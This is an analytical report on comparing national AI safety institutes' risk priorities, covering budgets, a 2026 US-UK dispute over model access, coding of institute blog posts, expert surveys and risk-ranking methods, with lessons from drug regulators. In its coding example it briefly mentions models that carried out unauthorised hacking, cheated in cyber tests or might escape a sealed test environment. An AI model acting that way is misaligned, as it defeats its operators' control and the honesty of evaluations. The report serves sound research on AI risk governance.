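Published budgets are hard to compare because they cover different periods. OMFIF listed $10 million for the US institute in 2024, £100 million ($127 million) for Britain's and C$50 million ($36 million) for Canada's, while Japan had not disclosed a figure. Canada budgeted its C$50 million over five years, or about $7 million a year, which is less than the American figure if that covered a single year. Britain's £100 million was an initial investment in the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the institute.

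Britain's AI Security Institute says its technical team has grown from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff. A larger institute can cover more subjects, so analysts should compare the share of work each institute devotes to a risk rather than the number of reports.

Unlike total budgets and staff numbers, grant programmes for a specific subject show which risks an institute prioritises. The British institute's alignment programme had raised £27 million by February 2026. An earlier programme on systemic safety, meaning the effects of AI on society and infrastructure, made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each in April 2025, for a total of £4 million at most. The difference suggests that the institute ranked alignment higher, but other organisations contributed to the £27 million, so the total may reflect their priorities as much as the institute's.

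### The dispute over access to models

In autumn 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. It reversed the decision in October. The institute could not insist on access because it has no legal power to make companies hand over models, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

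That June, the US government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Commerce Department was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. OpenAI limited the release of a new model the same month at the Trump administration's request, AsiaOne reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

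Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told the Reuters reporter Sandle that the UK AI Security Institute had received almost every frontier model before its release. But on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and gave it only to organisations in the United States. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to other domestic and international partners. The institute tested OpenAI's newest model, Astra, in the same week.

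Anthropic and OpenAI released more models on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported the White House request. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. A senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026) linked the request to concern about the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models.

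The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Narayan had lobbied for it behind the scenes. The restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump and of the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

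The accounts differ on how the dispute began. Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 as a result. The other reports describe a request, and Anthropic had withheld the model more than three weeks before any newspaper reported such a request. If the policy applied to every new model, as the US official said, it must have existed by early September. But the British institute tested Astra that week, so either the US had already finished reviewing it or the US applied the policy inconsistently.

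Little in this episode suggests that the two governments ranked risks differently. The White House's stated concern was cybersecurity, which is on both institutes' lists. The request came from a White House office, not from CAISI. In July, CAISI and the British institute had published a joint assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The reversal changed who could see the models and when. If the institutes had disagreed about priorities, the settlement would more likely have concerned what to test for.

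The dispute does suggest a familiar difference in values, with each government giving more weight to harm at home. The US government wanted to protect American systems first, although a British hospital or bank could face the same attack. This difference can delay a joint project even when both partners rank the same risk highest.

The two governments also disagree about remedies. Butcher reported that Narayan was about to argue that developers could not be left to regulate themselves, while Trump preferred to leave regulation largely to them. This does not prove that the governments disagree about risks either, since people who fear the same danger often disagree about regulation. The gap may also have been narrowing, because two days before the reported reversal, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents.

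The episode is therefore best understood as a contest over access. It still matters for joint work, because the British institute could not have kept a promise to test a particular model during those weeks, whatever its priorities. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had written in July that it was unclear whether and on what terms Britain would have access to the most advanced AI. A partner should find out who controls the models a project needs, and keep that separate from any measure of shared priorities.

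### Partnerships and joint exercises

Britain was already looking for partners other than the United States. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The British institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement in June.

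The renewed partnership with Canada followed on 13 October, two days after the reported American reversal. It builds on an agreement from May 2024 and has three parts:

- The governments will work on compatible security standards, so that each can recognise practices the other has approved.
- They will share more information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, and exchange lessons on domestic resilience. (The Five Eyes are the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.)
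- Their experts will meet regularly to discuss AI capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods.

The Cabinet Office said the governments "will" establish regular exchanges but are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which would cost the most. The announcement includes no budget and no list of risks to test. The only specific danger it mentions is AI-related cyber risk, which the Five Eyes countries had jointly warned about in June. The partnership is good evidence that Britain and Canada trust each other with sensitive material, but much weaker evidence that they would choose the same test.

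A joint exercise is more informative because each participant has to contribute work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the Network's ten members did in its three published exercises, held between November 2024 and July 2025. Nine members took part in all three, and the United States missed only the July 2025 exercise on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

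That absence came a month after Lutnick gave CAISI its new instructions, but it is not enough to show that the center had lost interest in the subject. The exercise included cyber risks, which Lutnick had put high on the list. The administration may have cared more about the risk itself than about working through the Network, or CAISI may have been busy reorganising. The United States hosted the Network's next meeting in December, which makes a lasting withdrawal unlikely.

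A member's contributions can be better evidence of its priorities than its attendance. Kenya was one of only two members outside the leadership to write new tasks for the agents exercise, and its tasks covered fraud, phishing and impersonation. Designing tasks takes effort, so this is reasonable evidence that Kenya ranks those risks highly. Its role in running the tests is weaker evidence. Adan and colleagues found no record that either Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three exercises, and noted that the documents do not show whether Canada's role was chosen or constrained. An analyst who treated that as a lack of interest would misjudge a country that signed a new security partnership the following year.

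### Coding the documents

Researchers turn documents into figures by coding them, which means assigning each passage or publication to a category according to written rules. To compare two institutes, analysts should first agree on a fixed list of risks and choose the same kinds of document from the same period. Two coders then code all the material independently. They calculate how far they agree before discussing their differences, because the final figures will not show disagreements they have settled.

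Published comparisons follow parts of this procedure. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six ways of governing AI, including the British institute, on the same six questions, using a four-point scale from strong to failing. Rost worked alone, flagged the borderline ratings and called independent raters the most important next step. The model for this is V-Dem, a research project on democracy that collects ratings from many experts and estimates how much they disagree. Adan and colleagues used three independent coders and shared rules, then discussed each disagreement until they reached consensus.

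*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, covers more countries but measures how prepared they are for AI risks. It uses public documents to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation, and fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents. A low score shows that a country is unprepared, which may be unrelated to how serious it considers the risk.

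The British institute's blog provides material for a worked example. Its page lists 41 posts from February to October 2026, each with a title and most with a one-sentence summary. Suppose two coders assign every post to its main subject, using six categories:

| Main subject | Coder 1 | Coder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and cyber defence | 9 | 14 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 2 | 2 |
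| Loss of control | 11 | 6 |
| Fraud | 1 | 1 |
| Effects on people and society | 4 | 4 |
| No single risk (methods, tools, partnerships) | 14 | 14 |

The coders disagree about five posts, which concern models that carried out unauthorised hacking, cheated in cyber tests or might break out of a sealed test environment. Both classifications are defensible. Coder 1 classifies the posts as loss of control because the model did, or might do, something its operators had not allowed. Coder 2 classifies them as cyber because the behaviour involved hacking or took place in a hacking test.

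Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, is high. The coders differ on 5 posts out of 41, or 12%. If each had kept the same totals but assigned the posts at random, they would have differed on about 76%, so

kappa = 1 − 0.12/0.76 = 0.84.

The coders disagree about the main result, which is the institute's leading subject. Coder 1's totals put loss of control first, and Coder 2's put cyber first. Many researchers would accept the kappa figure without further checks, but kappa gives five disagreements the same weight whether they are scattered across the categories or all point the same way. Analysts should therefore publish both coders' totals as well as kappa.

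The disagreement also affects comparisons between institutes. Of the 41 posts, 27 concern a particular risk. Coder 1 assigns 33% of these to cyber and 41% to loss of control, while Coder 2 assigns 52% and 22%. If each had coded a different institute, they could have reported a 19-point gap between two institutes with identical output. Each coder should therefore sort both institutes' documents. The analysts could also agree on the rule in advance, for example by giving unauthorised hacking its own category.

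### What public documents miss

Biological and chemical weapons account for only two of the 41 posts, although ministers named them among the institute's main concerns. The institute does far more work on these weapons than it posts about. Its trends report of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models and found that the models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Detailed results could help someone build a weapon, so an institute has good reason to publish few of them. Counting public posts will therefore most understate an institute's work on the risks it considers too dangerous to discuss.

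Classified work widens the gap between what institutes publish and what they do, and it affects some institutes more than others. A body with close links to intelligence agencies can do much of its work in secret, while a university institute publishes most of what it does. An analyst comparing their publications might wrongly conclude that only the university institute cares about the subjects it writes about. Partners with suitable security clearances can reduce this error by telling each other roughly what share of staff time goes to each risk, without describing the tests.

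An institute's budget partly reflects past priorities. Britain's initial £100 million went to a taskforce created under an earlier prime minister, and the specialists hired with such money may stay for years after ministers' concerns have changed. New spending is therefore a better guide to current priorities than total spending. If an institute with ten biologists hires six fraud specialists and no more biologists, fraud is probably becoming a higher priority, even though the institute still employs more biologists.

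Officials also write many public documents with their own ministers in mind. Mission statements will emphasize innovation if the government wants economic growth, or national security if it is worried about foreign rivals, even though the staff may go on running the same tests. This pressure affects test reports and job advertisements less, because a vacancy for a virologist, for example, commits money to a subject. Coders should record each document's intended audience and check whether the results change when they leave out speeches and press releases.

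Reading only English sources also biases the comparison. Rost left China out because a fair assessment would have required reading regulations in Chinese. The same problem applies to Japan, South Korea and France, whose institutes publish some material only in their own languages. Their English pages are written partly for foreign partners, so a coder who reads nothing else will see the priorities an institute wants to show foreigners.

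## Surveys and structured expert judgement

The institutes' documents rarely show how they weigh one risk against another, so a prospective partner may have to ask people directly. Researchers have surveyed AI experts about risk several times, and specialists in other fields have spent decades developing ways to get people to compare very different dangers. Their results show that a ranking depends on how the question is worded, what choices it allows and who answers it.

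### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 AI risks using a Delphi study. In this type of survey, participants answer anonymously over repeated rounds, see others' reasons, and may revise their answers. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three monthly rounds, held from September to November 2025.

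Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. They estimated how much harm each risk would do by 2030, on a five-level scale that covered ten kinds of harm. The table gives the thresholds for two of these kinds.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
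| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Each expert divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels, numbered from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). An expert who gave them 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points, in that order, would have given a mean severity of 3.45 and a 20% chance of catastrophe.

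These five risks had the highest mean severity on the assumption that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
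| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Competitive dynamics" means races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and hacking, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a system with the wrong goals. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong in both of the last two.

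The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. When they assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, only five risks stayed above 10%. Two of those, environmental harm and inequality, were not among the five most severe risks without that assumption. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from 17% to 7%. Two institutes could therefore rank risks differently just because only one expects governments to act.

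The order of the top five means little, since only 0.05 of a point separates them and the intervals overlap. The probabilities may also be too high. Some of the experts nominated themselves and may already have been worried, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Because each risk had its own group of raters, the ranking may partly reflect which subjects have the most worried specialists.

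The answers are also a year old. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that new models have since raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Institutes that want to compare their staff's views should survey them in the same weeks, or they may mistake a change in the technology for a difference in priorities.

### Real disagreement and different definitions

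In the second round, participants saw charts of everyone's first answers along with anonymous comments explaining them. The third round repeated this with the second round's results. This procedure can reveal that people who seemed to disagree had understood the question differently.

Suppose the staff of one institute give loss of control an average rating of 2 out of 5 and the staff of another give it 4. Their comments show that the first group was thinking only of an AI system seizing power, while the second also counted an AI agent deleting files against instructions. The organisers explain that both count, and everyone answers again. If the first group's average rises to 4, the two groups had been answering different questions. If it stays at 2, the disagreement is probably real, and the comments may show whether it concerns facts or values.

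Repeated rounds do not always solve the problem. One of the 24 risks was AI welfare, the possibility of harm to AI systems themselves. When the experts said who should be responsible for it, some were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to people. The severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warned against treating its low ratings as evidence that it is unimportant.

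For the other risks, typical estimates clustered around "substantial" harm, but the experts still differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also asked who was vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. They thought disagreement about vulnerability was mostly factual and that better evidence could settle it, while disagreement about responsibility was mostly about values.

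Agreement may grow between rounds even if people have not persuaded each other. Some may drift towards the majority because defending an unusual view is tiring, and some dissenters may drop out. Unchanged answers are also hard to interpret, because the organisers pre-filled later questionnaires with each person's earlier answers. This saved the experts time but made it easy to leave a rating unchanged without rethinking it. Anyone who copies the method should keep the answers from every round and ask people why they changed their answers.

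### How the question changes the order

In a simpler question, all the experts also chose up to three of the 24 risks that most concerned them over the next five years. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (27%), power centralisation (24%) and disinformation (22%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the most common choice was only about twice as popular as it would have been by chance.

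Overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency, came eighth among these concerns but only 20th by rated severity. An institute using the severity ratings would have put it near the bottom of its list, while one using the top-three question would have put it in the top third. Competitive dynamics, by contrast, tied for the highest severity score but were not among the five most common concerns.

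Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been weighing harms that the severity scale does not fully capture, or that some risks outside their own field were more prominent in their minds. The second explanation is possible because the two questions differed in who could answer them as well as in wording. Only the 111 experts who claimed knowledge of overreliance could rate its severity, whereas all 272 could choose it as a concern. Comparing those 111 experts' answers to both questions would show how much of the difference came from the question.

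If one institute surveys its specialists about severity and another asks all its staff for their top three concerns, the results may differ even if the two workforces think alike. Both institutes should ask similar groups the same question.

### Countries and professions

The paper reports how many experts came from each region but doesn't compare their ratings by region or country. MIT's *Delphi findings*, a guide to the study's interactive charts, doesn't describe a way to view the results by country either. The research team has posted its data, so other analysts could try the comparison if the files record where each expert lives.

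Of the 211 experts counted by region, 167 were from North America or Europe, 17 from Asia and two from Africa. About 31% of the whole panel rated weapons and cyberattacks. If the same share of the Asian experts did so, only about five people would represent a region with three members of the Network.

The study also cannot show how the institutes differ. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included experts at the South Korean and British institutes. But only 12 of the 272 experts listed government as their employer. Even if some institute staff described themselves as researchers instead, there were probably too few to compare one institute with another.

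Even with a larger sample, a difference between professions could look like a difference between countries. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked 111 AI experts whether catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap between safety researchers and the other two groups is large, though the exact figures are unreliable because only about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

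Suppose one institute surveys eight safety researchers and two industry engineers, and another surveys two safety researchers and eight industry engineers. If they answered like Field's respondents, the institutes' averages would be 1.97 and 3.17, even if nationality made no difference. The gap would still matter to a partner, because those people do the institute's work. But it could close within a few years as the institutes hired new staff, whereas a difference in national outlook would probably last longer. Surveys should therefore record each person's profession and compare answers within each profession.

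### The Singapore Consensus

Experts can also write a joint text. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical research on AI safety. A committee of eight had prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of the British institute and NIST. Participants commented on the draft in writing and in person over several rounds, and the final text was meant to capture "points of broad consensus" (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *Singapore Consensus*).

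Ten of the contributors worked for the institutes of six Network members: Britain, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The second edition was drafted in a similar way after a meeting in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. Its listed contributors include five people from the British, EU, Japanese and South Korean institutes. Neither edition lists a contributor from the American institute.

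The 2025 text sorts research into three unranked areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. Bengio and colleagues added a fourth area, society's resilience, because incidents were increasing despite attempts to prevent harm. They also listed research priorities for seven policy areas, again without ranking the areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health, AI agents, models that anyone can download, and loss of control.

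The 2026 edition comes closest to a ranking when it lists three priorities as critical after the past year's developments: dealing with misuse, making downloadable models safer, and testing and controlling systems that resist oversight. But the misuse priority combines cyberattacks, sexual abuse images and biochemical weapons, which institutes would probably assign to different teams. An institute that puts cyberattacks first and one that puts biological weapons first could both endorse it.

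The executive summary reports "a high level of expert agreement" but gives no figure. Neither edition's account of the drafting mentions a vote or a way to record dissent. The text may therefore show only that nobody objected strongly, as with the institutes' joint statements. Drafters who want broad agreement also have reason to soften or remove disputed points, which are the ones a prospective partner most needs to know about.

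The committee's draft probably influenced the result too, since it is easier to comment on a list than to propose a different one. The 2025 draft drew on the British and American agendas, so those agendas would resemble the Consensus even if nobody else shared their priorities. The Consensus is still good evidence that experts from rival countries and companies think the same research problems are worth solving. To learn which problems they would solve first, the organisers could have asked each participant to divide 100 points among the seven policy areas and published the results by institute.

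### Questions that force a choice

People readily agree with general statements. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

Ratings have a similar weakness, because a respondent can call every risk severe. The experts in the Delphi study had a separate 100 points to divide among the possible outcomes of each risk, so they could still give every risk a high score.

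The simplest way to force a choice is to ask each person to divide 100 points among the risks. Researchers can then use the answers directly to calculate the gap between two institutes' priorities. The format works best with a short list, since 24 risks would receive about four points each on average and many people would write only fives and zeros.

The question must also specify what the points stand for. Suppose an official thinks half of the institute's staff should work on biological weapons, and 60% already do. That official would give biological weapons 50 points if the points stood for the whole workforce, but none if they stood for the next ten posts. A partner that wants to know whether the institute could support its existing work on biological weapons should ask about the whole workforce. If the joint project depends on new staff, the partner should ask about the next ten posts.

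In best–worst scaling, respondents choose the most and least urgent risk from each of several short lists. Many people find this easier than assigning exact points to each risk. Finn and Louviere used the method in 1992 to compare food safety with other public concerns.

For seven risks, labelled A to G, an analyst could use the lists ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG and CEF, in which every pair of risks appears together exactly once. A respondent who picks the most and least urgent risk in each list has ranked all three, so seven questions produce all 21 possible comparisons. The answers can also reveal contradictions, such as ranking A above B, B above D, and D above A.

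The usual score for a risk is

score = (times chosen as most urgent − times chosen as least urgent) / times shown.

If 20 people answer, each risk appears 60 times. A risk they choose as most urgent 30 times and least urgent 6 times scores (30 − 6)/60, or 0.4. The score runs from −1 to 1.

Best–worst scaling suits international surveys because respondents don't have to decide whether a risk is a 3 or a 4. However, someone who thinks every risk in the survey is trivial could give the same answers as someone who thinks they are all catastrophic. The results therefore don't show whether partners would act at the same level of danger.

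Rankings also don't show how much greater one risk is than another. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the US Department of Homeland Security ran into this problem when it compared cross-border threats as different as terrorism, drug smuggling and invasive species. The department therefore added a step that converted the ranking into scores on a ratio scale, where 100 means twice as much risk as 50.

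AI institutes could do the same after a ranking exercise. If someone scores five risks at 100, 50, 25, 15 and 10, the total is 200, so halving each score converts it to a share of 100 points.

### Ranking risks after discussion

People may rank risks differently because they know different things. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) proposes giving everyone the same information first. Experts define the risks, decide which attributes matter (such as the number of deaths or the quality of the scientific evidence) and describe each risk on a standard summary sheet. Lay people or officials then use the sheets to rank the risks.

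A typical session has several steps:

- Participants read the sheets and rank the risks privately.
- They rank the attributes by importance, and the organisers calculate the order of risks that these answers imply.
- Each person compares the two orders and may revise the original one.
- The group discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking.
- Everyone makes a final private ranking, which may depart from the group's.

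Comparing the two orders can reveal inconsistencies. An official might say that deaths matter most but rank fraud above a hazard that kills far more people. The official may then decide that the ranking was careless, or that other attributes matter more than they first said. In the final private ranking, people can dissent after the group has reached its joint position, which the Singapore process apparently did not allow.

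Florig and colleagues created a test in which participants rank 22 health and safety risks at an imaginary middle school. Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, gave it to 218 risk managers. The managers' direct rankings were reasonably consistent with rankings calculated from the risks' attributes, although less so for a set the researchers called high-variance risks. The average correlation between two participants' rankings rose from 0.59 at the start to 0.86 at the end. Participants often ranked the risks similarly even when they disagreed about which attributes were important, which suggests that institutes with somewhat different values could still choose the same projects.

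Groups find it harder to agree on how to rank rare catastrophes. In 2012, three groups of Americans each spent five or six hours ranking ten homeland security hazards. All three put pandemic influenza first or second, but one ranked a terrorist nuclear detonation first and another ranked it sixth. The participants disagreed about how likely such an attack was, and the summary sheet could give only a very wide range for its likelihood. Institutes would probably have similar trouble ranking loss of control, because there is no long record of past disasters to estimate its frequency from.

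The method has worked outside the United States. Xu, Florig and DeKay (2011), in *Evaluating an analytic–deliberative risk-ranking process in a Chinese context*, tested it by having groups of Chinese lay people rank ten environmental hazards. Xu (2010), in *Risk Ranking*, reported that hints of cultural differences did not significantly affect how valid or repeatable the results were. This supports using the method in several countries but does not show that Chinese and American groups would rank the same hazards alike.

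### Checking that respondents use a scale alike

When institutes use rating scales, the same rating may mean different things to staff at different institutes, especially if the scale has been translated. One country's officials may reserve "very serious" for national emergencies, while another's use it for any crime worth investigating.

In 2004, King and colleagues proposed a check called anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary cases that every respondent rates on the same scale as the real question. In one of their examples, Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did. But the Chinese respondents also gave higher ratings to imaginary people with very little influence. After King and colleagues adjusted for this, the Mexican respondents had the higher ratings.

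Suppose two institutes ask their staff how serious the threat from AI-assisted cyberattacks will be next year, from 1 (slight) to 5 (extreme). The staff also rate three imaginary attacks:

| Question | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal £50,000 from a small company | 3 | 1 |
| A hospital cancels all appointments for two days | 4 | 2 |
| A large city loses power for a week | 5 | 4 |
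| The actual threat next year | 4 | 3 |

B is more worried than A, although it gave the threat a lower number in the last row. A considers the threat about as serious as the attack on the hospital, while B places it between that attack and the more serious power cut. With three vignettes, an analyst can sort answers into seven positions: below all three, level with one of them, between two neighbours, or above all three. A is in the fourth position and B in the fifth.

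The check assumes that respondents apply the same standard to the vignettes as to the real question, and that people in both countries understand each vignette in the same way. The hospital example would violate the second assumption if one country had a spare hospital in every town and the other had a single hospital for a whole region. If many respondents put the vignettes in an unexpected order, the writers should revise them.

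Such a check is needed even when the definitions are detailed. The Delphi study defined every level of its scale, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that the definitions might not be equivalent. Both a million deaths and a permanent authoritarian takeover of the world counted as catastrophic, although some people would consider the takeover far worse.

### Staff opinion and the institute's programme

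A well-designed survey may still mislead a partner, because an organisation's staff do not necessarily control its priorities. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 managers and experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked 31 environmental problems separately for cancer, other illness, ecological damage and harm to welfare, such as damage to property. Their rankings differed substantially from the EPA's priorities.

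The EPA devoted little effort to indoor radon, other indoor air pollution and global warming, which its staff considered relatively high risks. It spent far more on hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks, which the staff ranked medium or low. The agency's priorities were closer to public opinion, and to the laws Congress had passed in response to it, than to its own experts' estimates.

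The mismatch does not prove that the EPA was spending its money badly. The staff ranked the risks that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because an expensive programme was working. They also left out the cost of reducing each risk. The EPA had little legal power to act on some risks, such as radon in homes.

A survey of AI institutes should state whether respondents are to judge the danger with or without current efforts to reduce it. Otherwise, testers might rate cyberattacks as a moderate risk because their institute already works hard on them, and a partner might wrongly conclude that the institute would be willing to stop that work.

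Individual experts also cannot commit their employers. The contributors to the 2025 Singapore Consensus took part in their individual capacities, and the Delphi participants answered anonymously. These conditions encourage people to be frank, but they mean no institute has to act on the answers.

An institute can reduce this problem by asking a partner's staff to divide 100 points among the risks twice, first by their own priorities and then as they expect their institute to divide them. If ten testers would each give biological weapons 40 points but expect their institute to give 10, the institute running the survey should plan for 10, because the partner's director and ministry decide what the testers work on.

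## Decisions by medicines and accounting authorities under shared rules

Surveys show how officials say they would rank risks, while medicines regulators' public decisions show how they acted on risks. Several regulators often review the same drug, so researchers can compare their decisions case by case. The regulators follow similar scientific guidelines, many from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), but each makes its own decisions. They have agreed on most approvals of new drugs but disagreed on most public warnings.

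### Warnings about the same risks

Some side effects become known only after a drug goes on sale. The regulator may then publish a safety advisory, such as a website alert, a bulletin or a letter to doctors. Perry, Bhasale and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Analysis of Medicines Safety Advisories*, studied 1,441 advisories that regulators in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States issued from 2007 to 2016.

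Many of the advisories dealt with the same problem. The researchers therefore grouped those that concerned the same drug, or class of drugs, and the same risk, as they explain in *A descriptive analysis of medicines safety advisories issued by national medicines regulators* (2020). This left 680 separate risks. Brennan (2019), in *MHRA More Likely Than Other Regulators to Issue a Safety Advisory*, gives the rate at which each regulator warned, counting only drugs approved in its country:

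| Regulator | Risks of approved drugs | Risks it warned about | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK (MHRA) | 657 | 344 | 52% |
| Canada (Health Canada) | 635 | 317 | 50% |
| US (FDA) | 647 | 265 | 41% |
| Australia (TGA) | 619 | 183 | 30% |

*Postmarket Safety Communication for Protection of Public Health* (Bhasale, Sarpatwari and colleagues, 2021) reports that, for drugs approved in all four countries, all four regulators warned about only 40 of 573 risks, or 7%. Press reports often give 10%. Barbara Mintzes, one of the researchers, explained in the interview *Little Consistency Among Leading Nations Regarding Drug Safety Warnings* that the 10% figure counts the cases in which every regulator with the drug on its market had warned. For some drugs, that would be fewer than four regulators.

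The regulators might have ranked the risks alike and differed only in their decision thresholds, but the figures show that this cannot be the whole explanation. If only the thresholds had differed, the regulator with the lowest one would have warned about every risk that moved any of the others. Britain's regulator was the most active and warned about barely half. Australia's short list would also have fallen entirely within the other three lists, yet only 40 of its 183 warnings, or 22%, appeared on all of them. (The share would be somewhat higher without the drugs that some of the other countries had not approved.)

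Ignorance of one another's warnings is not a convincing explanation either. Bhasale and colleagues report that companies must tell the Australian regulator within 72 hours about any safety problem that has led a foreign regulator to act. Canada introduced a similar duty under a 2013 reform, which came too late to cover the whole study period.

The director of the FDA's surveillance office made a stronger objection in a commentary quoted by Brennan. He pointed out that some regulators have several types of advisory and that Perry and colleagues had not specified how they identified them. Regulators also announce new risks mainly by changing a drug's official label, so one that changed the label without issuing an advisory would appear to have done nothing. But *A comparison of the labeling of antineoplastic and supportive medicines* found that China, Japan and the United States agreed on whether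 a label should carry a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, in only 36% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if each had chosen at random with equal odds.

The law accounts for some of the difference. American and EU law make regulators responsible for telling the public about new drug risks. Bhasale and colleagues found no such duty in Canadian law, while Australian law allowed but did not require the regulator to release safety information. The Australian regulator also did not publish the warning letters that companies sent to doctors, so a researcher searching its website would have missed them. Australia's low rate may therefore be weaker evidence of its attitude to risk than it appears from the table.

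Regulators under the same law have also disagreed. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* (Zeitoun, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2014) covers 185 new medicines approved for the whole EU. Together, the websites of the French, Dutch, Spanish and British regulators carried 95 safety letters and withdrawal notices about these medicines, but only 20 (21%) appeared on all four.

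Agreement depended on how specific the question was. For 96% of the medicines, the French and Dutch regulators agreed on whether to publish any safety notice, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89. On the 95 individual notices, they agreed 73% of the time, and kappa fell to 0.27. Two AI institutes could likewise agree that a model is dangerous but warn the public about different dangers.

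A regulator could be concerned about a medicine and still not publish a notice. Zeitoun and colleagues found the withdrawal of Xigris, a treatment for severe sepsis, reported only on the French and British regulators' websites, although its maker had withdrawn it worldwide.

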